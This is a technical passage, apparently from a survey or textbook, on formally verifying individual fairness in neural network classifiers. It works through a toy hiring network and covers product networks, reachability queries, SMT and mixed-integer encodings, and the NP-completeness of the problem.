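δ_max = max |f(a) − f(b)| over all pairs with d(a, b) ≤ ε.

The network then satisfies the property for every δ of at least δ_max.

The sigmoid can turn equal differences in raw output into unequal differences in probability. Under the strict precondition, the largest difference in raw output in the hiring network is 0.6. At (1,2), the raw outputs are 0.28 and −0.32, which give probabilities of 0.570 and 0.421, a difference of 0.149. At (5,3), the raw outputs also differ by 0.6, but the probabilities are 0.926 and 0.872, a difference of only 0.053. Benussi and colleagues therefore keep the final sigmoid in the problem. A cruder alternative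 is to bound the raw difference and divide by four, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. This gives 0.15 for the hiring network, which is almost exact, but it would greatly overstate the difference if all the outputs were far from 0.

A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, computes the maximum. The program contains the network twice, once for each person, and both inputs can range over the whole domain. ReLU needs no approximation. For the sigmoid, the program uses two piecewise-linear functions, one that never rises above the curve and one that never falls below it, and binary variables select the segment. With 32 grid points, the error is about 0.00001.

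The solver keeps an upper bound on the maximum and gradually tightens it, so a user can stop it at any time and still have a valid guarantee. Benussi and colleagues stopped it after 180 seconds. The bound can exceed δ_max even if the solver finishes, mainly because the program uses the looser, linear version of the distance condition.

They certified networks with one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons on datasets about income, payment defaults, credit risk and violent crime. The bound necessarily grew with ε, and it tended to fall as they added layers. At ε = 0.25 it was above 0.5 for every model, and they conclude that similar people could be classified differently. A true difference above 0.5 would put two people on opposite sides of the threshold, but an upper bound above 0.5 does not prove that such a pair exists.

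Benussi and colleagues also used the program during training. For each training example, it found the similar person whose score differed most, and training penalised the difference. For networks with more than one hidden layer, this made the certified bound an average of 78,598 times smaller than simply removing the sensitive features did, and 27,739 times smaller than SenSR, an earlier method for fair training, did. Training took about three hours on average, and balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, rose slightly.

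These factors are less reassuring than they look, because they may mean that the network gives everyone nearly the same score. Two probabilities differ by at most 1, so a 78,598-fold reduction leaves a bound of at most about 0.000013. If 100 steps between similar people were enough to link any two people in the domain, all the scores would lie within 0.0013 of each other. This doesn't follow if the domain has gaps that no chain of similar people can cross, for example between the categories of a feature.

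A bound on scores also does not guarantee equal decisions. The hiring network passes with δ = 0.15, although six pairs get different labels. Conversely, a network fails with the same δ if it gives a man a probability of 0.95 and an otherwise identical woman 0.55, although it accepts both. The bound is most useful when the score itself matters, for instance when a bank uses it to set an interest rate.

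*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the difference in raw outputs, tested on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance and image recognition. The method verifies robustness, which limits the change in every input feature. A fairness version would have to let the sensitive features vary freely.

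### Requiring equal labels only where the network is confident

Athavale and colleagues keep the requirement of equal labels but apply it only if the network is confident about at least one of the two people. For a threshold κ and every two similar people a and b,

if conf(f(a)) > κ, then class(f(a)) = class(f(b)),

where conf is the largest softmax probability and class is the label. People count as similar if their sensitive features differ, their numerical features are within the tolerances and their other categories are equal. The formula requires every sensitive feature to differ, a reading that can hide violations, but the experiments vary one sensitive feature at a time.

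The constant-classifier argument no longer applies, because a chain from a confident rejection to a confident acceptance can pass through people whom the network classifies with low confidence, and the label can change there.

With κ = 0.64 and the strict precondition, the hiring network passes. A confidence above 0.64 requires a raw output above about 0.575 or below −0.575. At least one applicant meets this threshold in 24 of the 30 pairs, and the labels agree in all 24. The six pairs that the property excludes are exactly the six violations. The property leaves out close cases, where a sensitive feature is most likely to change the decision.

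For two classes, a bound on scores implies a result of this kind. If similar people's probabilities differ by at most δ, anyone whose probability is more than δ away from 0.5 gets the same label as everyone similar to them. The hiring network's bound of 0.149 therefore guarantees equal labels for κ = 0.5 + 0.149 = 0.649, close to the 0.64 above.

The confidence threshold again involves an exponential. With two classes, this is easy to remove, because a confidence above κ simply means that the two raw outputs differ by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). With n classes, the confidence depends on all the outputs at once. Athavale and colleagues bound it using only the largest output z_i and the second-largest m:

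Sig(z_i − m − ln(n − 1)) ≤ conf ≤ Sig(z_i − m).

(They print the lower bound with a plus sign before the logarithm, which would put it above the upper bound for three or more classes. Their error analysis agrees with the minus sign.) They then replace the sigmoid with 35 straight segments that Marabou can handle. Apart from the small error the segments add, the two bounds can differ by up to (n − 2)/(√(n − 1) + 1)², which is 0 for two classes, 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To certify a threshold, they have to run the check at a threshold lower by this amount.

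They tested small networks for fairness on two datasets. For German Credit, they proved fairness at κ = 0.5 for sex and for age in about 10 and 11 seconds. In a two-class network, only a tie has a confidence of exactly 0.5, so this is close to a proof of ordinary individual fairness. For the three-class COMPAS data, they found counterexamples for sex at every threshold. For ethnicity, they found counterexamples at 0.5 and 0.99 and proved fairness at 0.999 in almost three hours. When they ran the real network on the reported counterexample, its confidence was 0.969. So the network is unfair at thresholds below 0.969 and fair at 0.999, but its fairness at thresholds in between is undecided.

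The constant-classifier argument also helps to interpret a robustness result in the same paper. Athavale and colleagues report that their network for the Adult data gives similar people equal labels at all thresholds above 0.5, even when the numerical features can shift. A two-class network can hardly do this unless its label barely depends on those features. The network was right 77% of the time, but about three quarters of people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting that bracket would be almost as accurate.

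A high threshold can also make a proof empty, because a network whose confidence never reaches it passes automatically. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it a separate problem of calibration, the match between a network's confidence and its accuracy. As Kresse and colleagues point out, Athavale and colleagues did not check whether any input reaches the threshold, so the COMPAS proof at 0.999 may cover few people or none. Kresse and colleagues searched for the lowest threshold at which each of their own networks is fair, and confirmed that at least one input reaches it. In their robustness tests on the Adult data, no input reached the threshold at the largest tolerances, so those results were empty.

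Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, now consider the original definition too strict and propose a symmetric one, which requires equal labels only if the network is confident about both inputs. Instead of approximating softmax, they require the largest raw output to exceed the others by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)), a condition that every input with a confidence above κ satisfies. On a collision-avoidance network with 300 ReLU neurons, they proved the symmetric property at κ = 0.6 in just under two hours, while verification of the original property timed out.

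They defend the weaker definition by arguing that a person can review cases where the network is unsure. This is often reasonable for robustness, which they tested, but harder to accept for fairness. Suppose κ = 0.8 and a network accepts a man with 95% confidence but rejects an otherwise identical woman with 60% confidence. The symmetric property holds for this pair. Even if the firm reviews all uncertain cases, the man gets the job automatically while the woman has to wait for a review, solely because of her sex.

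Both the bound on scores and the confidence threshold depend on the scale of the raw outputs, which a developer can change without affecting any decision. If the hiring firm divided both output weights by ten, all 60 labels and all six violations would stay the same. But the largest difference in probability would fall from 0.149 to 0.015, making the network look ten times fairer by the bound on scores. It would also pass the confidence test at κ = 0.64, because no applicant's confidence would exceed 0.57 and there would be no pairs to check.

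## Turning a claim about pairs into a reachability query

A precondition and a postcondition together form a claim about every pair of people they cover, while a solver searches for a single example. The reachability problem connects the claim to the search. It consists of determining whether any allowed input leads a network to a given set of outputs.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, define it as follows. Given a network N, an input specification φ_in and an output specification φ_out, is there an input v for which

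φ_in(v) and φ_out(N(v))

are both true? Each specification is a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. As the title indicates, the problem is hard in the worst case.

For example, one could ask whether the hiring network rejects any woman with an interview score of 1. The input specification is x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 5, and the output specification is o ≤ 0. The answer is yes, because a woman with four years of experience has an output of −0.04. In verification, φ_out usually describes outputs that should never occur, so the desired answer is "no".

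The term "reachability" comes from software verification, where it refers to whether a program can get from its starting state to a given state. Sälzer and Lange point out that a program may need a very long chain of steps to get there, while a feed-forward network takes only as many steps as it has layers. The difficulty for a network is the continuous range of values it can take.

### Negating the claim

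A classifier is fair if every pair of people that satisfies the precondition also satisfies the postcondition. The negation is that at least one pair satisfies the precondition but violates the postcondition by getting different labels. Only the postcondition is negated, because a pair that fails the precondition can't show that the classifier is unfair.

This is now a reachability question, with the precondition as φ_in and the negated postcondition as φ_out. Biswas and Rajan formulated fairness verification for neural networks this way. They give the solver the negated postcondition so that a SAT result includes a counterexample pair and an UNSAT result proves that none exists. Zhang and Sun later described the formulation as a "general reachability problem".

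The definition by Sälzer and Lange does not allow "or", and two labels can differ in two ways, so checking the hiring network for fairness takes two queries. One is whether the network ever accepts a woman and rejects the man with the same score and experience, and the other is the reverse. The network is fair only if the answer to both is no. Likewise, the ten queries for the five race codes become 20. Solvers that support "or" can combine the queries.

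Zhang and Sun's description and the definition of reachability each involve a single input (x, s), but a violation of fairness involves two people.

### Why one run of the network is not enough

A local robustness query checks whether any input near a fixed input gets a different label. Boetius and Leue (2023) explain in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that one copy of the network is enough for this, because the label of the fixed input is known in advance. Running the network once on any other input then shows whether that input is a counterexample.

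The hiring network accepts the woman with a score of 5 and five years of experience. A robustness query that lets every feature change by at most 1 covers both sexes, scores of 4 and 5, and four or five years of experience. The network accepts all these applicants, so it is robust around her, but this gives no information about applicants with low scores. A query over the whole domain fails because the network rejects a woman with a score of 1 and five years of experience. This failure doesn't show unfairness, since the network also rejects the man with the same record. Kim and colleagues point out that robustness over a whole domain requires a classifier to give everyone the same label, which would make it useless.

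A robustness query could also let only sex change, but it checks local fairness for one applicant at a time, so such queries can't cover every applicant if scores and experience can be any real numbers.

No rule about single runs can separate fair networks from unfair ones. Suppose we had a list of permitted combinations of input and label, and a network was fair exactly when all its runs were on the list. A network that accepts everyone is fair, and so is one that rejects everyone, so the list must permit both labels for every input. It then permits every combination, so unfair networks pass too.

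Clarkson and Schneider introduced the term "hyperproperties" in 2008 for properties that relate several runs of a program. Individual fairness is a 2-safety property, which means that any violation of it can be shown with two runs. This is true even if the sensitive feature has many values, because labels that are not all equal must include two that differ.

Computer security researchers have long worked with properties of the same form, and Athavale and colleagues give information flow as an example. A program keeps a password secret if changing the password never changes what an outsider can see. Individual fairness is the same requirement, with the sensitive feature in place of the password and the label in place of what the outsider sees.

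### The product network

Security researchers check 2-safety properties by combining two copies of a program into one, so that a pair of runs of the original becomes a single run of the combination. Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, a framework for verifying and training fair networks, applied the idea to individual fairness. Their product network consists of two copies of the classifier side by side, with the same weights. If W is the weight matrix of a layer, the corresponding layer of the product network has the matrix

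[W, 0; 0, W].

The zeros mean that neither copy affects the other. The input concatenates the complete feature vectors of two people, and the query requires their non-sensitive features to match.

Huang and colleagues build this agreement into the network. The two copies share the non-sensitive inputs, and only the sensitive ones appear twice. This reduces the number of variables and makes the equality constraints unnecessary. The Adult data has 13 features, so encoding two people separately takes 26 inputs, but a query about race takes only 14 if the copies share the other 12 features.

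The construction for the hiring network takes three steps:

1. Keep one input for the score x1 and one for experience x3, and replace sex with two inputs, s and s′.
2. Copy the hidden neurons. The originals h1 and h2 read s, while the copies h1′ and h2′ read s′.
3. Copy the output neuron, which gives o = 0.2·h1 − h2 and o′ = 0.2·h1′ − h2′.

The first layer of the product network then has these weights:

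| Neuron | x1 | x3 | s | s′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| h2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| h1′ | 2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| h2′ | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.7 |

There is nothing to train, since every number comes from the original network. With x1 = 1, x3 = 3, s = 0 and s′ = 1, a single run gives o = 0.12 and o′ = −0.48, the known counterexample pair. The first fairness query is now an ordinary reachability problem:

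φ_in: 1 ≤ x1 ≤ 5, 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 5, s = 0, s′ = 1

φ_out: o > 0, o′ ≤ 0.

The second query has the same φ_in and the output specification o ≤ 0, o′ > 0.

Huang and colleagues prove that the translation is exact when both people are admissible. Every counterexample pair of the classifier then corresponds to an input of the product network that reaches the forbidden outputs, and every such input can be split back into a counterexample pair.

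In *CertiFair*, Khedr and Shoukry give each feature a tolerance δ_i, which they set to 0 for the non-sensitive features when they want the strict property. But their formula for the set of counterexamples requires |x_i − x′_i| < δ_i. No pair can satisfy this if δ_i is 0, so the set would be empty and every network would pass. The correct condition is ≤, which they use in their definition of similarity.

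They also add a final output |h − h′|, where h and h′ are the two labels, 0 or 1, so the output is 1 if the labels differ. They note that two ReLU neurons can compute the absolute value, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). The labels are harder to compute because they jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and a ReLU network is continuous, so it cannot reproduce a jump exactly. It is simpler to keep the two raw outputs and put the condition on their signs into φ_out, as in the hiring example.

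### Every violation in the hiring network

The hiring network is small enough that we can solve both queries by hand, even if scores and experience can be any real numbers in their ranges.

The second query, for a rejected woman and an accepted man, has no solution. As in the proof for scores of 3 or more, the network accepts anyone for whom h2 is inactive, so it can reject a woman only if h2 is active for her. Being male raises the sum in h2, so h2 is active for the man too. His output is 0.6 below hers, so the network also rejects him.

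For the first query, it helps to work out exactly whom the network accepts. If h2 is active for a woman, her output is 0.6x1 − 0.16x3, which is positive when x1 > (4/15)x3. If h2 is inactive, she is accepted anyway, and x1 is then at least 2x3, so the same inequality holds. The network thus accepts a woman exactly when

x1 > (4/15)x3.

For a man with h2 active, the output is 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 − 0.6. If h2 is inactive, x1 is at least 3.5 + 2x3 and the output is positive. The network accepts a man exactly when

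x1 > 1 + (4/15)x3.

At every level of experience, a man therefore needs to score one point more than a woman. The violating pairs are those that meet her threshold but not his:

(4/15)x3 < x1 ≤ 1 + (4/15)x3.

This region lies in a rectangle with experience from 0 to 5 years along the bottom and the score from 1 to 5 up the side. The men's threshold is a straight line from the bottom left corner to a score of 2⅓ at the right edge. The women's threshold runs parallel to it, one point lower, entering through the bottom edge at 3.75 years and reaching 1⅓ at the right edge. The violations fill the strip between the two lines. Inside the rectangle, the strip's height grows from zero at the corner to one point at 3.75 years, then stays constant.

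The part of the strip up to 3.75 years is a triangle with an area of 1.875, and the rest is a parallelogram with an area of 1.25. Together they cover 3.125 of the rectangle's 20 units, which is 5/32 or about 15.6%. The network accepts both applicants above the strip, in 5/6 of the rectangle, and rejects both in a triangle at the bottom right, which is the remaining 1/96.

The strip also explains why there are exactly six violations among the whole-number applicants. For any fixed experience, the violating scores form an interval of length 1 that includes its upper end but not its lower end, so it contains exactly one whole number. This score is 1 for zero to three years of experience and 2 for four and five years, which gives the six pairs in the table of outputs. The borderline pair at (1,0) is the corner of the rectangle, and it counts as a violation only because the interval includes its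 upper end.

Six of 30 pairs is 20%, while the strip covers 15.6% of the rectangle. Both figures are correct, but the first is a share of discrete pairs and the second a share of area. If the firm gives only whole-number scores, a solver that works with real numbers can return a spurious pair from the strip, such as a score of 1.5 with three years of experience, where the outputs are 0.42 and −0.18.

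The exact region also improves on the earlier proof, which covered scores of 3 or more. The strip never rises above 2⅓, so the network is fair for all applicants who score more than that.

### Describing the property with small networks

Some verifiers accept only simple specifications, such as a box of inputs and a condition on the sign of one output. Boetius and Leue showed how to fit a wide range of hyperproperties into this form by adding two small auxiliary networks. One turns a point in a box into the group of inputs to compare. The other takes these inputs and their outputs and computes a number that is at least 0 exactly when the outputs are acceptable. The designer chooses the weights of both networks, rather than training them, so that they express the specification exactly.

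For fairness, the first network takes a person's features, erases the sensitive one and produces one version of the person for each value that feature can take. Each version goes into its own copy of the classifier. The second network then checks whether every copy gives the highest score to the same class. This check needs only maxima and minima, which ReLU neurons can compute because max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b).

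For the hiring network, the check amounts to

max(min(o, o′), min(−o, −o′)) ≥ 0.

The first minimum is at least 0 if neither output is negative, and the second is at least 0 if neither is positive. For applicants with a score of 5 and five years of experience, the outputs are 2.2 and 1.6 and the result is 1.6, so the pair passes. For a score of 1 and three years, the outputs are 0.12 and −0.48 and the result is −0.12, which is a violation. The borderline pair at (1,0) gives 0 and passes, although the labels differ. Boetius and Leue acknowledge that their condition allows ties, so a firm that rejects applicants at exactly 0 would need a stricter condition.

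An alternative encoding uses one copy of the classifier for each value of the sensitive feature. If the solver accepts disjunctions ("or"), five race codes require a single query over five copies, whereas the product network requires ten queries over two copies each. Which encoding is faster depends on the verifier.

The auxiliary networks are more useful when people may also differ slightly in non-sensitive features. The two copies can't share those inputs, and a plain box can't require two values to be close. In an example about robustness, Boetius and Leue solve this by making the difference an input. For the hiring network, the box would contain the first applicant's experience x3 and a shift t between −1 and 1. The second applicant's experience is then min(5, max(0, x3 + t)), which is always in range and within a year of x3.

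Boetius and Leue prove that the combined network satisfies the simple specification exactly when the original satisfies the hyperproperty. They leave experiments to future work but name α-β-CROWN as a promising verifier because it can handle networks whose connections branch and rejoin in this way.

### Can a robustness verifier check fairness?

Biswas and Rajan write that existing robustness checkers cannot verify individual fairness, and Kim and colleagues say the same of α-β-CROWN and two other verifiers. Khedr and Shoukry also believe that the fundamental difference between local and global properties rules out existing techniques from robustness research.

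Biswas and Rajan tried this with DNNV, a framework that gives access to several verifiers, including Reluplex and Marabou, and found that these tools accept queries with only one input variable. This limits how a user can state the query, but an input variable can be a long list of numbers, and the product network puts both people into one list.

Kim and colleagues built such a merged network, with one input for each group, and ran α-β-CROWN on it. The verifier found counterexamples within seconds. This comes close to showing that robustness verifiers are suited to fairness, though Kim and colleagues present it as confirmation that such verifiers are unsuited to it. They had argued that a robustness query over the whole domain requires the same label for everyone, but the merged network avoids this problem. Their remaining objection is that α-β-CROWN stops at the first counterexample and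 does not report what share of people the network treats fairly. A developer who wants to know how unfair a network is needs that figure, but the yes-or-no question can be answered without it.

Finding a counterexample is often much easier than proving that none exists, so this experiment alone does not show that such tools can certify a fair network. Athavale and colleagues provide better evidence. Their proofs for the German Credit data used two copies of a network and an extended version of Marabou. Khedr and Shoukry themselves passed their product network to PeregriNN, an existing verifier for ordinary input-output properties. So the claim is right about robustness queries on a single copy of a network, but wrong about the tools.

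It was probably more accurate a few years earlier. Boetius and Leue recall that in 2017 researchers found global robustness, which also compares pairs of inputs, infeasible to verify with the tools of the time.

However, a verifier that treats the merged copies as just another network may do the same work twice, because it does not use the fact that the two halves are identical. Huang and colleagues made five networks fair by setting all the weights on the age input to zero, so that changing someone's age could not affect the output. Fairness follows immediately from the zero weights, but their tool, PyFair, took 1,798 seconds to prove it for a network with nine hidden neurons and 40 seconds for another, and it reached the 1,800-second limit on the other three. Part of the reason is that PyFair explores the possible combinations of active and inactive neurons one at a time. It was much better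 at finding violations. On product networks for 17 ordinary classifiers, with two or three sensitive features at once, it found counterexample pairs in 15.

The standard file format long made it hard to specify that the two halves are the same. The first version of VNN-LIB, the query language for many neural network verifiers, allows only one network with one input and one output. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists hyperproperties among the properties it cannot express without special tooling. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that users worked around this by merging networks beforehand. They object that verifiers then cannot reuse results about one copy when analyzing the other, and that users no longer verify the same file that a company deploys.

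Matthew Daggitt, one of the developers, announced the new version on the *vnn-list* mailing list in December 2025. A query can now declare a second network as "equal-to" the first, meaning both must come from the same file. For the hiring network, the user would declare two copies, require equal scores and experience, set sex to 0 in one and 1 in the other, and state the forbidden outputs. Roy and colleagues expect large gains in efficiency because a verifier can reuse bounds from one copy in the other, but verifiers still have to be written to do this. In their work on robustness, Athavale and colleagues already use the link between the copies. They track the difference between the two runs from layer to layer and report that this makes verification significantly faster.

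## Solving the query as a set of constraints

Constraint solvers are programs built for questions like the two fairness queries for the hiring network. The user states the conditions, and the solver searches for values that meet all of them. It either finds a counterexample pair or proves that the conditions contradict each other, so no such pair exists. Unlike enumeration, this also works for domains too large to list, because a solver can handle whole ranges of scores together.

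ReLU networks suit this approach because they are piecewise linear. Once we fix which neurons are active, the network is a linear function and the query is a list of linear inequalities. Linear programming can find a solution to these inequalities, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

The number of branches makes the query hard to solve. Biswas and Rajan point out that n neurons produce 2^n branches. The product network has two copies of every neuron, so a fairness query can have up to 2^(2n) branches.

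### One neuron in two encodings

Most exact solvers for these queries use either SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) or mixed-integer programming. The two differ in how they express the choice at each neuron. In the hiring network, the second hidden neuron has the following sum and output for a woman:

z = −0.2x1 + 0.4x3 and h = ReLU(z).

The sum ranges from −1, for a score of 5 and no experience, to 1.8, for a score of 1 and five years of experience.

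An SMT solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic, so it accepts the choice as it stands:

(z ≥ 0 and h = z) or (z < 0 and h = 0).

A mixed-integer program has no "or". One extra variable b, which must be 0 or 1, represents the choice:

h ≥ z

h ≥ 0

h ≤ z + 1·(1 − b)

h ≤ 1.8·b

If b = 1, the first and third constraints force h = z, and the second then requires z to be at least 0. If b = 0, the second and fourth force h = 0, and the first requires z to be at most 0. The constants 1 and 1.8 come from the bounds on z and are large enough that the constraint for the other value of b never excludes a real applicant.

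This is the "big-M" encoding, and it works only if z has finite bounds. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, note that such bounds are guaranteed in general only if the input specification limits every input. A fairness precondition normally does this by giving each feature a range.

### The hiring query, branch by branch

The product network for the hiring example has four hidden neurons, two for the woman and two for the man, which gives 16 branches. The sum in the first neuron is at least 2 for a woman and 2.5 for a man, so this neuron is active in both copies. That leaves four branches, which depend only on the second neuron in each copy.

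If both second neurons are active, the query "woman accepted, man rejected" becomes

1 ≤ x1 ≤ 5 and 0 ≤ x3 ≤ 5

−0.2x1 + 0.4x3 ≥ 0

0.6x1 − 0.16x3 > 0

0.6x1 − 0.16x3 − 0.6 ≤ 0.

The second line makes the woman's neuron active. The man's sum is 0.7 higher, so his neuron is active too. The last two lines are the conditions on the outputs. The known counterexample pair, with a score of 1 and three years of experience, meets all the constraints.

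The other branches work the same way:

| Woman's second neuron | Man's second neuron | Woman accepted, man rejected | Woman rejected, man accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | Solutions, such as score 1, three years | None: his output is 0.6 below hers |
| Inactive | Active | Solutions, such as score 1, no experience | None: her output is at least 0.4 |
| Active | Inactive | None: his sum is always above hers | None: his sum is always above hers |
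| Inactive | Inactive | None: his output is at least 0.5 | None: her output is at least 0.4 |

Two of the eight systems have solutions, both in the first direction. Five of the six whole-number violations fall in the branch where both neurons are active. The sixth is the borderline pair with a score of 1 and no experience.

Each of the six "none" entries can be proved, because when a list of linear inequalities has no solution, some combination of them yields a contradiction. For instance, with both neurons active and the woman rejected, her output satisfies o ≤ 0, while accepting the man requires o − 0.6 > 0. Together these give −0.6 > 0. A solver can report the combination it used, and a reader can check it without trusting the solver.

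### Skipping most of the branches

Solving four small systems is easy, but a product network with 200 neurons has about 10^60 branches, so solvers must be able to discard many branches at once.

An SMT solver can skip branches by recording why an earlier one failed. In the third row of the table, the woman's neuron is active and the man's is not. These two choices alone cause the contradiction, whatever the outputs are. The solver records that they can't occur together and skips every later branch that contains both. In a larger network, a conflict between two neurons removes a quarter of all branches.

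A mixed-integer solver drops the requirement that b be a whole number and solves the resulting easier problem, called the relaxation. Suppose we want the highest output a man can get when the network rejects the matching woman. If that maximum is not above 0, no violation exists in this direction. When b can take any value from 0 to 1 in both copies, the maximum is about 0.13, which neither proves nor rules out a violation. The relaxation reaches this maximum by setting h2 to 0.49 for a woman with a score of 1.22 and no experience, although the true value of h2 for her is 0.

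The solver then splits on her neuron. If the neuron is inactive, the network can't reject her, so this half is empty. If it is active, the man's output is at most −0.6. This single split settles the direction, without a split on the man's neuron. The method is called branch and bound.

How well it works depends on the constants in the encoding. If we had used loose bounds of −10 and 10 on the woman's sum, the first relaxation would give a maximum of 2.28, which is the highest output of any man in the domain, even without the condition on the woman. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes an encoding with the tightest possible relaxation for a single neuron. For a woman with a score of 1 and no experience, it allows only the correct value of h2, 0, while the relaxed big-M encoding allows up to 0.51. But this encoding adds variables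 for every input of every neuron, and its relaxation can still combine choices at different neurons that cannot occur together, so it is sometimes slower in practice.

Mixed-integer programs can also require the inputs to be whole numbers, which removes spurious pairs, such as those with a score of 1.5. The highest output the network gives a woman whose male counterpart it rejects is 0.6 for real-valued inputs. For whole-number inputs it is 0.56, which occurs at a score of 2 and four years.

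### Why no known method is always fast

These shortcuts don't always help. Reachability is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem is still NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer, one output and simple ranges as specifications.

The proof turns a 3-SAT problem into a network. A 3-SAT problem gives a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C" and asks whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. Its output is a reward minus a penalty.

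The reward is the sum of |x_i − ½| over all n variables, and two ReLU neurons compute each term. It reaches its maximum of n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The penalty has one ReLU neuron per clause. For "A or B or not C" it is

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 1 if A and B are false and C is true, and 0 for every other assignment of true and false. The output can therefore equal n/2 only if the inputs describe an assignment that makes every clause true. Anyone who could quickly decide whether the network reaches n/2 could quickly solve 3-SAT.

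A fairness query is a special kind of reachability query, with two identical halves, so it might have been easier. A small change to the construction shows that it is not. Call the network's output y, add a binary sensitive feature s, and let the new network give the positive label if

y − n/2 + s/2 > 0.

Since y never exceeds n/2, everyone with s = 0 gets the negative label. If some assignment satisfies the formula, the matching input with s = 1 gets the positive label, and the network is unfair. If no assignment does, and each clause has three different variables, y is at most n/2 − 1. This bound also holds for fractional inputs, because moving inputs away from 0 and 1 lowers the reward by at least as much as it lowers the penalty for an unsatisfied clause. Everyone then gets the negative label, and the network is fair. So deciding whether this network is fair is as hard as solving the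 formula.

NP-completeness also requires that every "yes" answer have a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Guy Katz and colleagues, who first published the result in 2017, suggested using the input itself as the proof, but Sälzer and Lange point out that Katz's group never ruled out inputs with an enormous number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use the list of active and inactive neurons, which can be checked with a linear program. They also found an error in the original reduction. The component meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 accepted every value in between, so the network could reach the target without a valid assignment. Katz and colleagues fixed this error in a later version.

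The proof from the list of neurons also shows that the problem is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs there are. Restricting the weights helps much less, since the problem remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is one of three values, one negative, one positive and zero.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, and trained networks may not resemble the networks that encode logic puzzles. Many branches are empty because no input produces their combination of active and inactive neurons. In a network with two input features and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line. A hundred lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2^100 combinations can occur. But this number grows quickly with the number of features, and fairness datasets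 have about 12 to 20.

### Thirty hours per network

Biswas and Rajan tested Z3, a widely used general SMT solver, on its own with fairness queries for 25 neural networks. The networks had 10 to 318 neurons each and were trained on data about bank marketing, credit risk and income. With a limit of 30 hours per network, Z3 reached a verdict on one, an income network called AC6, and timed out on the other 24. Dividing the domain into smaller parts did not help by itself. They made progress only when they also removed inactive neurons.

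This result reflects Z3's limits more than the difficulty of the networks. GC-3, the credit network with nine hidden neurons, was among the 24 failures. Its product network has 18 hidden neurons, so it has at most 262,144 branches. Solving each branch as a linear program, at 100 per second, would take about 44 minutes. Requiring whole-number inputs would make each branch harder to solve, but 30 hours would allow about 40 times as long for each one.

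Akash and colleagues compared their tool HyFair, which uses mixed-integer programming, with Fairify, which uses Z3 together with division and pruning, on 20 of the same networks. HyFair found more violating pairs in 17 of them, including five where Fairify found none. On AC6, HyFair took an average of 0.3 seconds to find the first pair, while Fairify took 139 seconds. They also found that Z3's pairs tended to lie close together, while the mixed-integer solver's came from different parts of the domain.

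The comparison of times does not isolate the effect of the solver, because Fairify spends much of its time on preparation. The two tools also define violations differently. HyFair counts a pair as a violation if the scores differ by more than 0.05, even if the labels agree, whereas Biswas and Rajan's condition requires different labels. If a network has one output per class, HyFair's formula compares only each person's highest score. As written, it would find no difference between a man whom the network accepts with a score of 0.9 and a woman whom it rejects with a score of 0.9.

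HyFair's proofs of fairness deserve more caution than its counterexamples. Akash and colleagues write that they certified two marketing networks, BM4 and BM7, as fair. Yet their own results list violations that Fairify found in both, and Huang and colleagues also found pairs with different labels in both. The 0.05 tolerance might explain the conflict for BM4, but it can't for BM7, where changing the sensitive feature spread the scores over about five separate bands, each 0.05 wide. Perhaps the solver found no pair within its 100-second time limit and Akash and colleagues counted this as a proof.

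### Solvers built for ReLU networks

General SMT solvers treat each ReLU as an "or" and may split it into two cases early. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, postpones these splits. It extends the simplex method, a linear programming algorithm that starts from a trial solution and repairs one violated constraint at a time. Reluplex treats a neuron's sum and its output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU relation.

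In the hiring query, for example, the trial solution might have a score of 5, no experience and a value of 2.1 for the man's second neuron. That makes his output 0, so the network rejects him as the query requires. But the neuron's sum is −0.3, so its value should be 0. Reluplex can repair this by changing the value to 0 or by changing the inputs until the sum matches, and then it continues the search. It splits a neuron into two cases only if repairs keep failing for that neuron. Many neurons never need a split because Reluplex answers the query first.

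Its successor, Marabou (2019), combines the same kind of reasoning about active and inactive neurons with linear programming. Neither tool was designed for fairness, but *DeepGemini* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that Marabou can check it. DeepGemini builds a product network from two copies of the classifier that share their non-sensitive inputs, and Marabou searches for an input on which the copies predict different classes.

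They prove that a network is fair exactly when, for every input to the product network, some class wins in both copies. A class wins only if it scores strictly higher than all the others, so the theorem fails for ties. A network that always gave two classes the same top score would count as unfair even if it always chose the first of them. This error can cause a false alarm but not a false proof of fairness.

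Xie and colleagues trained 120 networks with four hidden layers of 10, 20 or 30 neurons. Half of them learned from data with deliberate bias and half from a fair version of the same data. For the German Credit networks, the query was whether age affects the decision for people who hold a house. For the COMPAS networks, it was whether race does for women under 25. DeepGemini reached a verdict on every network:

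| Training data | Networks | Counterexample found | Proved fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Fair | 60 | 17 | 43 |

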